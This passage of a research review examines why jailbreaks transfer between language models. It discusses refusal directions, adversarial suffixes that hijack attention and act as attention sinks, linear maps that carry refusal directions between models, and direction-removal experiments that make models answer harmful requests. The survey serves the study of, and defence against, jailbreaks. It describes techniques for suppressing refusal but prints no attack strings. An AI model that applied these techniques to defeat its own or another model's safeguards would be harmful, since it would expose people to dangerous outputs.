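A better test is to deliberately increase the push along the refusal direction in the source model and check whether the suffixes then work more often on the target. Ball and colleagues tried to use their findings to strengthen attacks, but the gains were small. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that suffixes designed to suppress the source model's refusal direction transferred much better than ordinary suffixes to several models, but hardly at all to Llama 2. This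 is the strongest evidence that movement along the direction in one model helps an attack on another. However, they also changed the kind of reply the search aimed for, which may account for some of the improvement.

In the bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for suffixes that reproduce a chosen shift in the source model's activations, rather than suffixes that make a particular reply likely. One shift made the model answer in German, and the other pushed it away from refusal.

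The German suffixes transferred well to new prompts and models. But a suffix can contain a request for German in words that any model understands, so this result doesn't show that a shift away from refusal would also transfer. The anti-refusal suffixes produced their intended behaviour less fully. They were good at preventing stock refusal phrases, but fewer replies counted as jailbreaks under a stricter judge, so moving activations away from refusal did not always produce a harmful answer.

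### How a suffix suppresses refusal

To see why a suffix might push one model and not another, we need to look at how it affects the activation just before the reply. The suffix and the request occupy different positions in the text, and only attention carries information from these positions to the template tokens at the end. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel. In a given head, the contribution of an earlier token i to a later token j is

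contribution = Aⱼᵢ × (xᵢ W)

where xᵢ is the earlier token's activation, W is a fixed matrix, and Aⱼᵢ is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1. The head computes a score for every token it can attend to and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

Aⱼᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(score) over all these tokens

Attention weights have a fixed total, so a token with a very high score reduces the weight on all the others. A suffix can therefore weaken the request's influence without containing an argument against refusing.

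Suppose one attention head attends only to a harmful word in the request and one token of the suffix. With all of the attention weight, the harmful word would move the last template token's activation 8 units along the refusal direction, while the suffix token would not move it along that direction. The harmful word's attention score is 2. If the suffix token's score is 0, the harmful word gets 88% of the weight and moves the activation 7.0 units. Raising the suffix token's score to 2, 4 or 6 reduces this movement to 4.0, 1.0 or 0.1 units.

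The movement is along a single direction, but it isn't proportional to the change in the score. Based on the gradient at a score of 0, raising the score by 4 should reduce the movement by about 3.4, but the true reduction is 6.1. The scores are also products of two activations, which adds more curvature. The contributions would add up if the attention weights were fixed, so Golden had to hold the weights at their values for one text to get a linear map from a language model. An adversarial suffix, however, works largely by changing those weights.

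Arditi and colleagues saw this pattern in Qwen 1.8B when they examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. These heads normally attended to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix present they attended mainly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. A random suffix did not have this effect.

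In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested whether a jailbreak needs the template tokens to attend to the suffix. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and built 1,200 suffixes for it, each on a single request. When they blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the reply tokens from attending to the suffix made attacks fail only occasionally.

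The suffix must do more than produce an agreeable opening for the model to continue. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves, blocking the route to the template tokens still made most of the attacks fail.

They also tested whether this route was enough to cause a jailbreak. They took 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same harmful request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. When they copied the output of the attention step at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, the failed prompt usually succeeded. Most of a suffix's effect therefore passes through a few tokens at the end of the prompt, which supports Ball and colleagues' decision to measure activations there.

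### Stronger capture, wider success

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a dominance score, the share of the attention output at the last template token that comes from a given part of the prompt. If c is the summed contribution from that part and t is the total from all parts, then

dominance = (c · t) / (t · t)

For example, suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), so the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is 12/16 = 0.75, and the request's is 4/16 = 0.25. The dominance scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1.

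Ben-Tov and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes from the automated search had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind of added text they tried, including random words, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly all of the attention output and the request for almost none. They call this hijacking. The handwritten jailbreak dominated attention less, so readable jailbreaks may suppress refusal through a different mechanism, even if they end up moving activations in a similar direction.

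Suffixes that hijacked attention more strongly also worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance at layer 20 and the share of requests jailbroken was 0.55. This is moderate, so much of the difference between suffixes must have other causes. But the correlation persisted when dominance was calculated only from prompts that the model had refused. Dominance in these failed attacks can't simply reflect the model's compliance, as the suffix push in a successful attack could.

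Ben-Tov and colleagues then weakened the effect directly. They reduced the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their normal size, but only for the 1% with the highest attention weights. On sets of attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time, this lowered the success rate to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen 2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. The models' scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two percentage points or less. The method works without identifying which tokens belong to the suffix, so these results suggest that unusually strong attention to a few tokens is an important cause of jailbreaks in all three models.

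*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, connects this capture of attention to a more general pattern in language models. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens. The first token of a text, punctuation and chat template markers often become sinks. The researchers found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Weakening these tokens' influence reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it raised success by up to 276%, which would take a 10% success rate to about 38%. Both figures are maximums, so typical effects were presumably smaller.

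They also found that the sinks caused changes along the refusal direction, which accumulated from layer to layer until the activation was much less aligned with refusal. In the example above, the suffix only takes weight away from the request, but a sink can also add a change of its own that counteracts the refusal signal. The combined effect on the last activation is still a push along a direction, but it comes from many attention steps, each of which responds nonlinearly to the text.

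### Does the capture of attention carry over?

Attention sinks could help explain transfer because they occur in many language models. If the same kinds of token attract attention in two models, a suffix built from such tokens could weaken refusal in both, even if the models' gradients were not aligned. But different models may turn different suffix tokens into sinks, and a token's score depends on each model's learned weights.

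*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) examined why attacks built on open models do not work consistently on commercial ones, and found evidence that an attack's effect on attention often fails to carry over. The added text drew the source model's attention away from the words that revealed the harmful intent, so the model failed to detect that intent. The same text did not have this effect on the target model.

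We can't tell how common this is from Ben-Tov and colleagues' correlation, because it concerns how many requests a suffix works on within one model. A direct test would check whether a suffix's dominance in the source model predicts its dominance in the target. If it usually doesn't, two models could have similar refusal directions and still be jailbroken by different suffixes, because a suffix that captures attention in one model would leave the other attending to the request.

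## Do models share the representations that jailbreaks exploit?

The refusal direction and the capture of attention describe what happens inside one model. For the same jailbreak to work on a second model, the two models must have something in common. *Linear correspondence between models* is the proposal that a linear map takes one model's activations and refusal direction to the other's. But two models could also share jailbreaks because they place the same texts near each other, because their safety training left the same gaps, or because they respond to text in similar ways despite working differently inside.

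### Fitting a map between two models

To fit a map from model A to model B, researchers run the same texts through both models and record the activations h_A(x) and h_B(x) for each text x. They choose the matrix M and offset b that make M h_A(x) + b as close as possible to h_B(x), usually by minimising the sum of squared errors. They then check the map on texts they did not use for the fit, because M has enough entries to fit many pairs of activations even if the models have nothing in common. If both models have activations of 4,096 numbers, M has almost 17 million entries and can reproduce 4,000 unrelated pairs exactly.

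A map that passes this check can still be hard to interpret, because a free linear map can stretch some directions and flatten others. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by only 0.1 along one axis in model A, while formal and informal requests differ by 5 along another. In model B, harmful and harmless requests differ by 4. The map can multiply A's first axis by 40 and reproduce B's refusal direction perfectly, even though A separates harmful from harmless requests much more weakly than B does.

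Rotations and reflections can't do this because they preserve every length and angle, so a difference of 0.1 in A stays 0.1. Researchers who allow only these maps therefore get a good fit only if both models arrange the texts in nearly the same shape.

The choice of texts matters too. If half are harmful requests and half are harmless, the difference between the two groups may be the largest in the data. The best rotation will then align this difference in A with the one in B, even if little else about the two models matches.

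### Carrying a refusal direction to a model without attention

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried to transfer refusal between models with different designs. Llama 3.1 and Mistral are transformers, the usual design, which relies on attention. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a running summary as it reads each token instead of using attention.

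They fitted a rotation on harmful and harmless prompts and used it to transfer a harm probe from Llama to Falcon-Mamba. The probe is a linear classifier that predicts from an activation whether a request is harmful. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. Llama's probe scored 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba's activations, as did Falcon-Mamba's own probe. Both also scored 1.00 on prompts that Bosco and Srinivasan had matched for wording and sentence structure, so superficial differences alone don't explain the scores.

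When the rotation was fitted on mismatched pairs, with each model's activations taken from a different prompt, the carried probe's score fell to 0.33. The rotation therefore has to be fitted on activations for the same text. But if the mismatching often paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, it also destroyed the contrast between the two groups, which the rotation needed. A stricter control would mismatch prompts only within each group. If the probe still scored 1.00, the two models might have little in common beyond that contrast.

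Bosco and Srinivasan got better evidence by leaving one category of harmful request out of training at a time and testing the probes on it. Across eight categories, the carried probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged 0.95, and they tended to do badly on the same categories. On the hardest category, the carried probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. Some categories may be hard for any probe, which would explain part of this agreement.

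The carried direction was also useful when labelled prompts were scarce. With the same few labelled prompts, one can either fit a map from Llama or estimate a direction in Falcon-Mamba from scratch. When both methods wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the carried direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts from a new category, compared with 62.8% for the direction estimated from scratch. The carried direction drew on Llama's much larger set of labels, but those labels could help in Falcon-Mamba only if the two models represent harm in similar ways.

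A direction that detects harm might not control refusal, so Bosco and Srinivasan also removed the carried direction from each model's activations. For comparison, they removed a random direction carried through the same map. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model, also without attention, and Zamba2 combines attention with state-space layers.

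| Model | Direction from | Nothing removed | Carried direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | Llama | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing Llama's direction had about as much effect as removing Falcon-Mamba's own, which raised the figure to 41.5%. The result for RWKV-6 is weaker, because removing even a random direction made it answer almost a third of the requests. In Zamba2's attention layers, the effect was too small to be conclusive. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each have only one safety-trained version, so nobody can yet repeat these tests on a second.

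The random directions are also a weak baseline. Bosco and Srinivasan removed any part of them that lay along the model's own refusal direction, so these directions had little chance of affecting refusal. The comparison shows that a carried direction works because it resembles the model's own refusal direction, but it is weaker evidence about how accurate the map is elsewhere.

Removing the direction that a free linear map carried from Falcon-Mamba to Llama raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 79.0%, whereas removing Llama's own direction raised it only to 50.5%. Accurate transfer alone can hardly explain why the carried direction had the larger effect. The map itself may have contributed, since it had been fitted to Llama's activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

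### Maps fitted on general text

A map fitted on text unrelated to harm can't directly learn the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Sadeghi and Becker fitted free linear maps between versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. On new neutral text, the maps accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations. On the texts used to study truthfulness and sentiment, they accounted for 13% to 47%. The relationship between these models' activations is therefore partly linear, and the maps were less accurate on text that differed from the text used to fit them.

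Single concepts transferred better than these figures suggest. When a probe for truthfulness or sentiment was transferred to another model, it kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of that model's own probe. These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement because the models' own probes had nearly perfect scores. On a scale without that ceiling, transferred probes kept 65% to 79%.

Directions carried from one model to another were less reliable at changing behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker calculated them as differences between average activations, like the refusal direction, and they had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. The direction closest to refusal, which makes a model say it doesn't know an answer, had only 30% to 79% of the effect when carried over. They did not test refusal of harmful requests.

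In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 general conversations to learn maps between seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then used the maps to transfer refusal directions from one model to another. On three sets of harmful requests, these directions suppressed refusal much more effectively than directions transferred by five other methods. So a map can transfer a refusal direction without having been fitted on harmful requests.

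However, their map isn't linear. To predict each layer of one model, it takes a weighted mixture of the other model's layers, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the output of a small nonlinear network. The mixture's weights change with the text, whereas *linear correspondence between models* requires the same matrix for every text.

One of the five other methods was ordinary linear regression from one layer to another. Sudakov and colleagues used each map to predict activations, then checked how often the true activation was the closest to the prediction among the activations for 300 test prompts. For models of similar size, this happened 83% of the time with their map and 54% with regression. Guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time, so a linear map captures a great deal.

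The gap between 54% and 83% doesn't prove that the true relationship is nonlinear. Regression had to estimate millions of matrix entries from about 1,000 conversations, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of these models' activations. Sudakov and colleagues' own method reached 73% when each layer was matched to only one other, so some of the improvement came from combining several layers.

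In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used far more data, 500,000 passages of general text, to fit maps between labelled concepts in a small Gemma model and the activations of other language models. A rotation was better than linear regression and three other methods at finding the matching concepts and at steering the models towards them. With this much text, overfitting is less likely to explain why regression did worse. The result suggests that the models arrange many ordinary concepts at similar angles to one another.

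These experiments support a partial linear correspondence between models' representations, good enough to carry some individual directions from one model to another. This is not enough to explain why jailbreaks transfer, because the map would also have to hold for adversarial suffixes. Sadeghi and Becker's maps lost accuracy even when they moved from encyclopaedia sentences to questions and reviews.

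### Do similar models share more jailbreaks?

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the published version of their 2025 paper, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) directly compared how similar models' representations are with how well jailbreaks transfer between them. They tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models, with 10,329 inputs in all. They measured similarity on harmless prompts, so the score doesn't depend on how a model handles jailbreaks.

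Suppose we run five harmless prompts through two models and list each prompt's two nearest neighbours in each model. If prompt 1's neighbours are prompts 2 and 3 in model A, and prompts 2 and 5 in model B, the lists share one of two neighbours, so prompt 1 scores 0.5. The models' similarity is the average score over all the prompts. Angell and colleagues rarely found a similarity above 0.5.

This score can be 1 even when the relationship between the models is not linear. Suppose four prompts lie at 1, 2, 4 and 8 along a line in model A, and at the cubes, 1, 8, 64 and 512, in model B. Every prompt has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the similarity is 1.

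An exact linear relationship can also get a lower score. Suppose three prompts lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) in model A, and model B stretches the first axis tenfold, which moves the second prompt to (10, 0). The first prompt's nearest neighbour is the second in A but the third in B. The other two prompts keep their nearest neighbour, so the similarity is two thirds if we count one neighbour per prompt.

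Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred better when the models were more similar and when the jailbreak was stronger on the source model. The effect of strength is weak evidence about what the models share, because it would also arise if some jailbreaks were better than others on almost any model, much as some images are easy to attack in nearly every classifier.

The effect of similarity is more informative, but similar models may also have similar training data and designs, or the same developer. Angell and colleagues deliberately changed similarity to separate its effect from these other factors. They trained one model, the student, on another model's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safeguards, but not on the other model's replies to such requests.

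They did this with three pairs of models. The similarity of one pair, a Gemma 2 model and a smaller Qwen 2.5 model, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked more often on the model it had imitated. This was true for both a fixed collection of jailbreaks and suffixes built separately on the student before and after training.

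Weaker safeguards in the student are unlikely to explain the increase, though the training might have weakened them despite the added refusals. Angell and colleagues counted only jailbreaks that scored above a set strength on the student. If its safeguards were weaker, a larger number of mediocre jailbreaks would pass this threshold, which should lower their average success on the other model. The other model did not change, so the increase must come from a change in which jailbreaks worked on the student.

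This is the best evidence that making two models more alike makes jailbreaks transfer between them. It doesn't show that a similar arrangement of neighbours causes the transfer, because a student that imitates another model's answers also comes to respond to text in a similar way. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but the rise in transfer did not follow the same curve, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. The increase in transfer also fits Zou and colleagues' suggestion that suffixes built on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from GPT-3.5's answers.

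When one model is fine-tuned from another, the original's activations alone can be enough to predict whether a jailbreak will transfer to the new version. *One Leak Away* (2025) made such predictions for versions fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 chat model and was right about 75% of the time or more.

### Gaps left by safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attributed jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text fluently and be safe, and a jailbreak can make these aims conflict. For example, a role-play can make a refusal look like a failure to follow the user's instructions.

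They called the second weakness mismatched generalisation. In pretraining, a model learns to read many more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may be able to read a request written in a cipher without having learned to refuse such requests.

Jailbreaks could transfer for these reasons even if the models' activations had no linear relationship, because most developers train their models in broadly similar ways. Angell and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that transfer is a by-product of safety training. They observe that jailbreaks in which the model plays a persona transfer far more often than ciphers do. In their view, personas exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

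The two weaknesses would produce the same pattern, though, so the difference between personas and ciphers is compatible with both explanations. Nearly every assistant has learned to follow instructions, so a persona can set that training against safety in most of them. A cipher works only on a model that can read it and has not learned to refuse requests written in it.

Training a student model on another model's harmless answers increased transfer, although the student learned nothing from the other model about which requests to refuse. Shared gaps in safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation. But jailbreak suffixes transferred easily to Meade and colleagues' lightly safety-trained copy of Llama 2 and hardly at all to Meta's chat version, so similarity on harmless prompts may not be the whole explanation either.

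### Interference between features

A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions if the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that changing one feature also slightly changes the measured values of others.

Suppose a model stores three features in a plane, along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction. If the first feature represents harm and only that feature is active, at strength 1, the harm reading is 1. Adding the second feature at strength 1 reduces the reading to 0.5, and adding the third at the same strength reduces it to 0. An attacker could therefore hide the harm by mentioning two unrelated things that activate the other two features.

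Overlaps in a real model would be smaller, but there could be many more of them. Their small effects would then add up, as small changes to pixels do in the 2014 explanation. This is a linear account of how features interfere within the activations, but it does not require the model to respond linearly to its input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became easier to attack as they packed more features into each dimension. It noted that superposition could arguably predict transfer as well, but left open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

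Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily an attacker could fool the network, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. So the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from toy models, and the experiments did not cover jailbreaks of language models.

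For superposition to explain transfer, the same features would have to overlap in the same ways in both models. If each model's arrangement of features were random, the topics that interfere with harm in one model would be unlikely to do so in the other. Two models related by a rotation would have the same interference, because a rotation preserves the angle between every pair of directions. An unconstrained linear map can change those angles, so it would not guarantee the same interference.

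Puri and colleagues' success with rotations therefore fits the superposition account but supports it only indirectly. Steering a model towards a concept requires the map to get the large differences between concepts right. Interference depends on many small overlaps, which a map could get wrong without much effect on steering. Superposition also differs from Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features, because two features can interfere without either being a fragile pattern in the data.

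### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

Gupta and colleagues proved that attacks on the input always transfer between two networks that compute the same function. They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. Changes to the pixels that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others. Changes to one classifier's activations fooled that classifier but rarely the others, though they occasionally transferred when made in the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much.

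For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors placed before the request in place of token embeddings. The vectors can take any values, so they need not correspond to any text. The team optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to jailbreak one model, then copied them unchanged into other models with activations of the same width. The copied soft prompts mostly had no effect. The method was unstable, and results varied widely between runs even on the source model, which the team says limits their conclusions.

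The soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions during training, for a total of 13 models. Soft prompts built on one model consistently worked on others, often as well as on the source. When any two of the 13 models processed the same text, their activations had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

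Some pairs of independently developed models nonetheless scored as high as 0.99 on centred kernel alignment, a measure of similarity that ignores rotations. Two models would score this high if they arranged texts in a similar shape but used different coordinates. An attack copied directly from one to the other would then fail, but it should work once converted to the second model's coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* found that aligning two models' representations restores the transfer of attacks on activations. This favours *linear correspondence between models* over the view that independently trained models have nothing in common internally.

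### Why image jailbreaks fail to transfer

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In a common design, an image network turns the picture into vectors, a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can take as input, and the language model writes the reply. An attacker can make small changes to an image until the model answers a harmful request.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 models. The images jailbroke the models they were built on but almost never any others, even when the researchers built one image against eight models at once. The images transferred partially between models that started from identical weights and differed only in the amount of further training. They did not transfer between models with identical starting weights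 if one had been trained in a single stage and the other in two.

Text jailbreaks did transfer between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues built suffixes on two models at a time, without images, and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when the target used the same language model as the source. Sharing an image component made little difference.

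Gupta and colleagues argue that an image jailbreak behaves like an attack on activations, because each projector converts images into vectors in its own way. To test this, they skipped the projector and directly optimised the vectors that the language model normally receives from it, and these attacks transferred. They also compared the vectors that different projectors produced for the same ordinary images and found no pair of models with similar vectors. Both results suggest that the projector is what stops image jailbreaks from transferring.

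Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the failures. An image has very many adjustable values, so the search may find a solution that works only on the source model. Soft prompts have the same problem. In a model whose activations have 4,096 values, a soft prompt of 80 vectors has more than 300,000 adjustable values, whereas a 20-token suffix involves only 20 choices from a vocabulary. The failures might therefore reflect overfitting rather than a mismatch between the models' representations.

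But the soft prompts that worked across the 13 Llama versions had as many adjustable numbers as those that failed between unrelated models. The vectors optimised after the projector could also take any values, yet they transferred. Overfitting may make transfer less likely, but these results suggest that it can't prevent transfer when the models' representations match.

Image jailbreaks and soft prompts thus give fairly good evidence that attacks on activations need matching representations, but text jailbreaks may not need them. If two models respond to text in nearly the same way, a suffix can work on both without any linear map between their activations. Models that respond alike will often also have similar neighbours, so Angell and colleagues' results don't show whether transfer depends on a shared arrangement of activations or a shared way of responding. A useful test would measure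 jailbreak transfer between models that reply almost identically to a wide range of prompts but have low representational similarity. Frequent transfer between them would favour shared responses over shared representations as the explanation.

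## Is safety encoded along one direction or in a more complicated way?

Most tests of how suffixes push a model's activations, and of maps between models, used a single refusal direction for each model. Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction stops most refusals. But a direction can control a behaviour without being the only thing that represents it, so jailbreaks may also act on something else.

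### Four possibilities in two dimensions

Suppose an activation is two numbers, x and y. A model with one refusal direction might refuse when x is above 3, whatever y is.

A model with several directions might refuse a request when x is above 3 or y is above 3, where x could measure danger and y could measure how far the request exceeds the model's abilities. Lowering x would then not stop the model from refusing a request at (0, 5), because y is still above 3. The model encodes both quantities linearly, since each is a position along a fixed direction, but the rule that combines them isn't linear. If the model instead refused when x + y is above 3, it would be using only one direction, the diagonal (1, 1).

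A cone is the set of all combinations of a few basis directions with non-negative weights. For example, a model that refuses when x + y is above 3 will refuse a harmful request at (2, 2), which scores 4. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the request leaves (0, 2), removing (0, 1) leaves (2, 0), and removing the diagonal (1, 1) leaves (0, 0). The score falls below 3 each time, so the model answers. Removing any other direction between the two axes also brings the score below 3. These directions form a cone that controls refusal, even though the model's rule depends only on the diagonal.

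In a nonlinear encoding, the model might refuse when two coordinates, x and y, have the same sign. Harmful requests lie at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and harmless ones at (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference between their averages gives no refusal direction. No straight line separates the groups, but the sign of xy does. The same shift can also have opposite effects. Lowering y by 4 turns a refusal at (2, 2) into an answer, and an answer at (−2, 2) into a refusal.

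Evidence for several directions, or for a cone, does not by itself show that the encoding is nonlinear. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) proposes a smaller change to the single-direction account. It keeps the one direction but adds a constant offset, so harmless requests need not lie at zero along it.

### Different refusals, one control

Models refuse for many reasons besides danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, professional advice, questions too vague to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

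Adding any of these directions to the activations nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each model normally refused half of each group. Adding the hate-speech direction at high strength made Gemma refuse every prompt. Adding the direction for incomplete questions made it refuse 92% of the harmful prompts and 94% of the harmless ones.

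At these strengths nearly every prompt gets a refusal, so the directions can hardly differ. But the directions also followed a similar trade-off between the two kinds of refusal as the researchers increased the strength from a low level, except in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete questions barely changed the refusal rates. The directions differed more in the wording they produced. For example, some led to short expressions of confusion and others to warnings about illegality.

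Removing directions gave less uniform results. Removing one category's direction overturned 0% to 14% of Gemma's refusals, depending on the category, 14% to 39% of Llama's and 1% to 74% of Qwen's. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories overturned 81% of refusals for Gemma, 70% for Llama and 87% for Qwen. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% of refusals it overturned in Gemma's mixed test set.

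A simple model could explain both the middling cosines and the success of the mixture. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a category-specific part, and all these parts have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, and removing one of them takes away only half of the shared part. Averaging all 11 directions shrinks the specific parts relative to the shared one, so removing the average takes away eleven-twelfths of the shared part. One direction could therefore control most refusals even if each category, with only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, gives a poor estimate of it.

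Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many directions called features. A small core of features was active across the categories, while a larger number were active only for particular topics or styles of refusal. The directions they rebuilt from each category's refusal features had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

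Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled more carefully for topic. They compared safety refusals with refusals of questions that a model can't answer, such as one about a fictional person. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one for each type of refusal and an answerable version of each. In six models, the cosine similarity between the two refusal directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

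A linear probe trained on the safety prompts classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, when guessing would give 50%. This second probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names, which would help little with identifying dangerous requests.

Some models look simpler when researchers consider only harmful requests. *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs*, a forum experiment, found that the refusal directions computed at different middle and late layers of Llama 3.1 8B were closely aligned. Control over refusal was strongest earlier, around layers 8 to 11.

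### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effects instead of subtracting average activations. They started with a random direction and used gradients to adjust it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as those found by subtraction, or better, and on average lowered scores on a truthfulness test by 40% less.

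They then extended the search to cones, looking for perpendicular basis directions whose non-negative mixtures would all control refusal too. They tested each cone by removing 256 randomly chosen mixtures one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the mixtures worked badly, and this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

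In the two-dimensional example, a model whose refusal depends on a single diagonal direction also has a cone of directions whose removal stops refusal. Finding a cone therefore doesn't show that its basis directions belong to separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues went on to test whether they do.

Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged in that layer, but can change it in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, and removing either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Later layers compute nonlinear functions of the whole activation, so a change along one direction can change the component along another.

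They proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the other and the activations at any layer. They found several directions that approximately met this standard and still controlled refusal better than a random direction, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the usual refusal direction.

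Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. It could also mean that several directions each contribute part of a single score. In the diagonal example, x and y don't affect each other, and removing both lowers the score more than removing only one. The researchers also note that they trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

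At least one of these directions matters for attacks that change the prompt as well as for those that change activations. Wollschläger and colleagues built suffixes designed partly to suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes greatly reduced its presence in the activations and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. A suffix can therefore work partly through a direction that Ball and colleagues' suffix push doesn't measure, which may be one reason shifts at right angles to the refusal direction mattered in their regressions.

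### Recognising harm and refusing

The usual refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so it can't separate recognising harm from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by looking at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at two places, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers.

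Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to other answered requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. The first position therefore seems to encode harm, and the second whether the model will refuse.

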